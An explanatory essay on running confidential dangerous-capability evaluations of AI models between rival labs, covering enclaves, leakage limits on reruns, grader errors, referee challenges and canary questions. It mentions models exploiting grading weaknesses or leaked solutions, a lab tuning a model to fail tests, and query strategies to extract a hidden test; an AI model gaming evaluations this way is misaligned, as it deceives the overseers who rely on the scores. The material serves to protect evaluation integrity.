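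According to Trask and colleagues, whoever launches an enclave gets only one special power, which is to switch it off. Lab X could use that power to end the evaluation if it had second thoughts halfway through. A third party should therefore host the enclave, or the labs should count an unexplained shutdown as a fail.

Two labs that don't trust any chipmaker could use cryptography alone, exchanging scrambled messages that reveal only the final result. *TRUCE* compares the methods on Llama 2 7B, a small public model. At the measured speeds, 400 short questions would take about 21 seconds with a trusted third party or an enclave, but about 82 minutes and 15,000 gigabytes of traffic with cryptography. Today's leading models are far larger and write long answers, so cryptography alone is not yet practical for Lab X.

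Lawyers for both labs then check the team's report, as lawyers for AB InBev and SABMiller did with their clean team's. People tend to add helpful details, and a remark that the model did "especially well on nerve agents" would tell Lab Y more than the labs had agreed to share. An enclave can release only what the approved code allows, so the lawyers have to check the output format before the run.

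### What each kind of result reveals

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A report with *N* possible results can carry at most log₂ *N* bits.

| Report | Possible results | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whole percentage | 101 | About 6.7 bits |
| Exact number correct | 401 | About 8.6 bits |
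| Right or wrong for every question | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 400 bits |
| Pass or fail for 20 successive versions | 2²⁰, or about a million | 20 bits |

These are upper limits. If everyone already thought the model had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the result would carry only about 0.3 bits on average. Bits also don't measure a secret's value, since Lab Y might learn from a single pass that a strong competitor is about to reach the market.

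Repeated results can together reveal much more than any single result, as with the average prices of firms that share data. Suppose the model gets 244 of 400 questions right, and a rerun without one question gives 243 of 399. If the other answers haven't changed, the drop from 244 to 243 means the model got that question right.

Rounding hides this, because both results come to 61 per cent. But Lab Y could instead leave out all 100 chemistry questions. If the score then falls to 56 per cent, Lab Y can work out that the model got between 73 and 79 of them right, despite the rounding.

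Lab X can also learn about the test by changing the model. If the original model fails but a version with all knowledge of toxins removed passes, the test probably contains many questions about toxins. Lab X could then concentrate on hiding that knowledge and leave other dangerous knowledge in place.

### How many reruns are safe?

The labs could set a limit by agreeing on the total number of bits that all the reports together may carry. Dividing that total by the maximum for one report gives the number of reports allowed. If the labs accept 20 bits, a twentieth of the total for question-by-question results, they can have 20 pass-or-fail results, three whole percentages or two exact scores.

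Lab Y could learn all 400 results in far fewer than 400 runs if it could choose a different set of questions for each run and see the exact score. This is the same problem as an old puzzle about finding counterfeit coins by weighing groups of them on an accurate scale. Each score carries at most 8.6 bits of information, so Lab Y would need at least 47 runs. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) gives a formula for the number of weighings when there are many coins, 2*n* ÷ log₂ *n*, which comes to about 93 for 400 questions. Bernt Lindström found a way to construct such a set of weighings, according to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012). Banning changes to the questions between runs prevents this attack.

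The risk of a lucky pass can limit reruns more tightly than leakage does. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one run by luck, because its answers vary from run to run. Its chance of passing at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 9.75 per cent for two runs, 14 per cent for three and 64 per cent for twenty. If the labs will accept a risk of no more than 10 per cent, they can allow only one rerun before Lab Y writes new questions, although the limit on leaked bits would have allowed 19.

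Organisers of machine learning competitions have the same problem when entrants keep submitting models to a hidden test. *The Ladder* (2015) calculates that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. It proposes publishing a new score only when an entrant clearly beats its previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that this rule works well with many submissions but may be vulnerable to entrants with many accounts. The cap on reruns should therefore cover Lab X's subsidiaries and contractors too.

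A better scoring rule can't fully replace the cap. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) concludes that a useful score always leaks some information, and recommends limiting submissions or watching for nearly identical ones.

### What a bare pass can hide

A report that reveals almost nothing about the model or the test also reveals almost nothing about mistakes. Suppose Lab Y's answer key is wrong for 161 questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 239, so every model would pass. The enclave would still run this useless test correctly and sign the result.

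A pass also can't show whether Lab X tuned the model to fail. Lab X could guess the usual topics and train the model to answer them wrongly, without seeing any of the questions. People who read the full records have a better chance of noticing something odd. When NIST staff used an AI tool to search the records of their own tests, they found cases in which models had used leaked solutions or exploited weaknesses in the grading, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

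Grades can also be wrong. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models, one question came from a landlord who wanted to keep out families and disabled people without breaking the law. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and the automatic grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI found that such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After checking many by hand, it concluded that they explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on that test. The research organisation RAND measured average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points in automatic graders.

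Suppose Lab X's model scores 244 and fails. If the grader wrongly accepted five answers, the true score is 239 and the model should have passed. Lab X can't point to those five answers because it hasn't seen the questions or the grades, and it doesn't know that the score was close.

### Challenging a result without opening everything

Lab X needs some way to challenge the result that doesn't give it the whole test. Several are possible, and they catch different mistakes.

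| Method | What it can catch | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Lab Y publishes the test's design | Unsuitable topics or unfair rules | The topics, but no questions |
| The labs first run the test on well-known public models | A test that is far too easy or too hard | Nothing about Lab X's model |
| A referee inspects random questions | Bad questions and wrong answer keys | The sample, to the referee |
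| A referee regrades the answers | Grading errors | Questions and answers, to the referee |
| Another evaluator runs a different secret test | Many faults in Lab Y's test, and some tuning | Another result about the model |
| Lab X proves its score mathematically | A false score | The questions, which have to be public |

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping the questions private and the design public. They compare this to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. This is a good minimum for Lab Y, although a detailed list of topics would also make it easier for Lab X to tune its model.

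Random inspection works best when errors are common. If 161 answers in the key are wrong, a referee who checks ten questions at random will miss all of them only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Rarer errors require a larger sample. *TRUCE* calculates that if 5 per cent of a test's questions are bad, checking 100 at random would miss them all about 0.6 per cent of the time. Checking that many would expose a quarter of Lab Y's test, but checking only 40 would miss all 20 bad questions about 12 per cent of the time.

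*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove mathematically that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score. The method uses public questions, so the proof is useful only after Lab Y retires its questions. Publishing questions about weapons could be dangerous even after they are retired.

In most disputes, regrading by a referee is the best choice, because it addresses the complaint directly and reveals the secrets to only one more person. The referee should first check that the team used the agreed model, questions and code. If people ran the evaluation without an enclave, the referee has to rely on signed notes and witnesses. An enclave leaves a signed record, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns that the strength of this evidence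 depends on the hardware, the manufacturer and an up-to-date list of what the software should look like.

The referee then regrades the answers without knowing the original marks and reports only that the result stands, changes or is too uncertain to use. Regrading all 400 would take about 33 hours at five minutes an answer. The labs could save time by regrading only scores within 20 of the line, but asking for a regrade would then reveal that the score was close. To avoid this, the chair could order the regrade privately and release every report after the same fixed delay. Lab X should get one challenge per run, since every ruling reveals a little more, and should pay for it if the result stands.

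### Deleting the data without destroying the evidence

The labs can't delete all the evidence on the day of the test, because the referee may need it. They might allow 30 days for a challenge. If only people run the test, the chair keeps one sealed copy of the questions, answers and grades, and everyone else destroys their notes. An enclave would lose the evidence when it shut down, so it has to first save an encrypted copy that can be opened only with keys from both labs and the referee. Under the agreement, a lab that refuses to provide its key should lose the dispute, so that Lab X can't block its own investigation.

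After 30 days, the chair and the referee destroy what is left, but the team members' cooling-off period continues. If an enclave is used, only the people who checked grades need a cooling-off period.

Lab Y can also set a trap by adding two unscored questions about a toxin that doesn't exist. If one of Lab X's later models recognises the toxin's invented name, the questions have probably leaked. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar trap, in which a security researcher sent fake secrets to companies that run AI models and watched for anyone who used them. A service that passes customers' requests to such companies then cut off three of them, apparently including one that ran models only in enclaves. If no later model recognises the toxin's name, the questions may still have leaked, because Lab X could have removed the two fake ones before training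 on the other 400.
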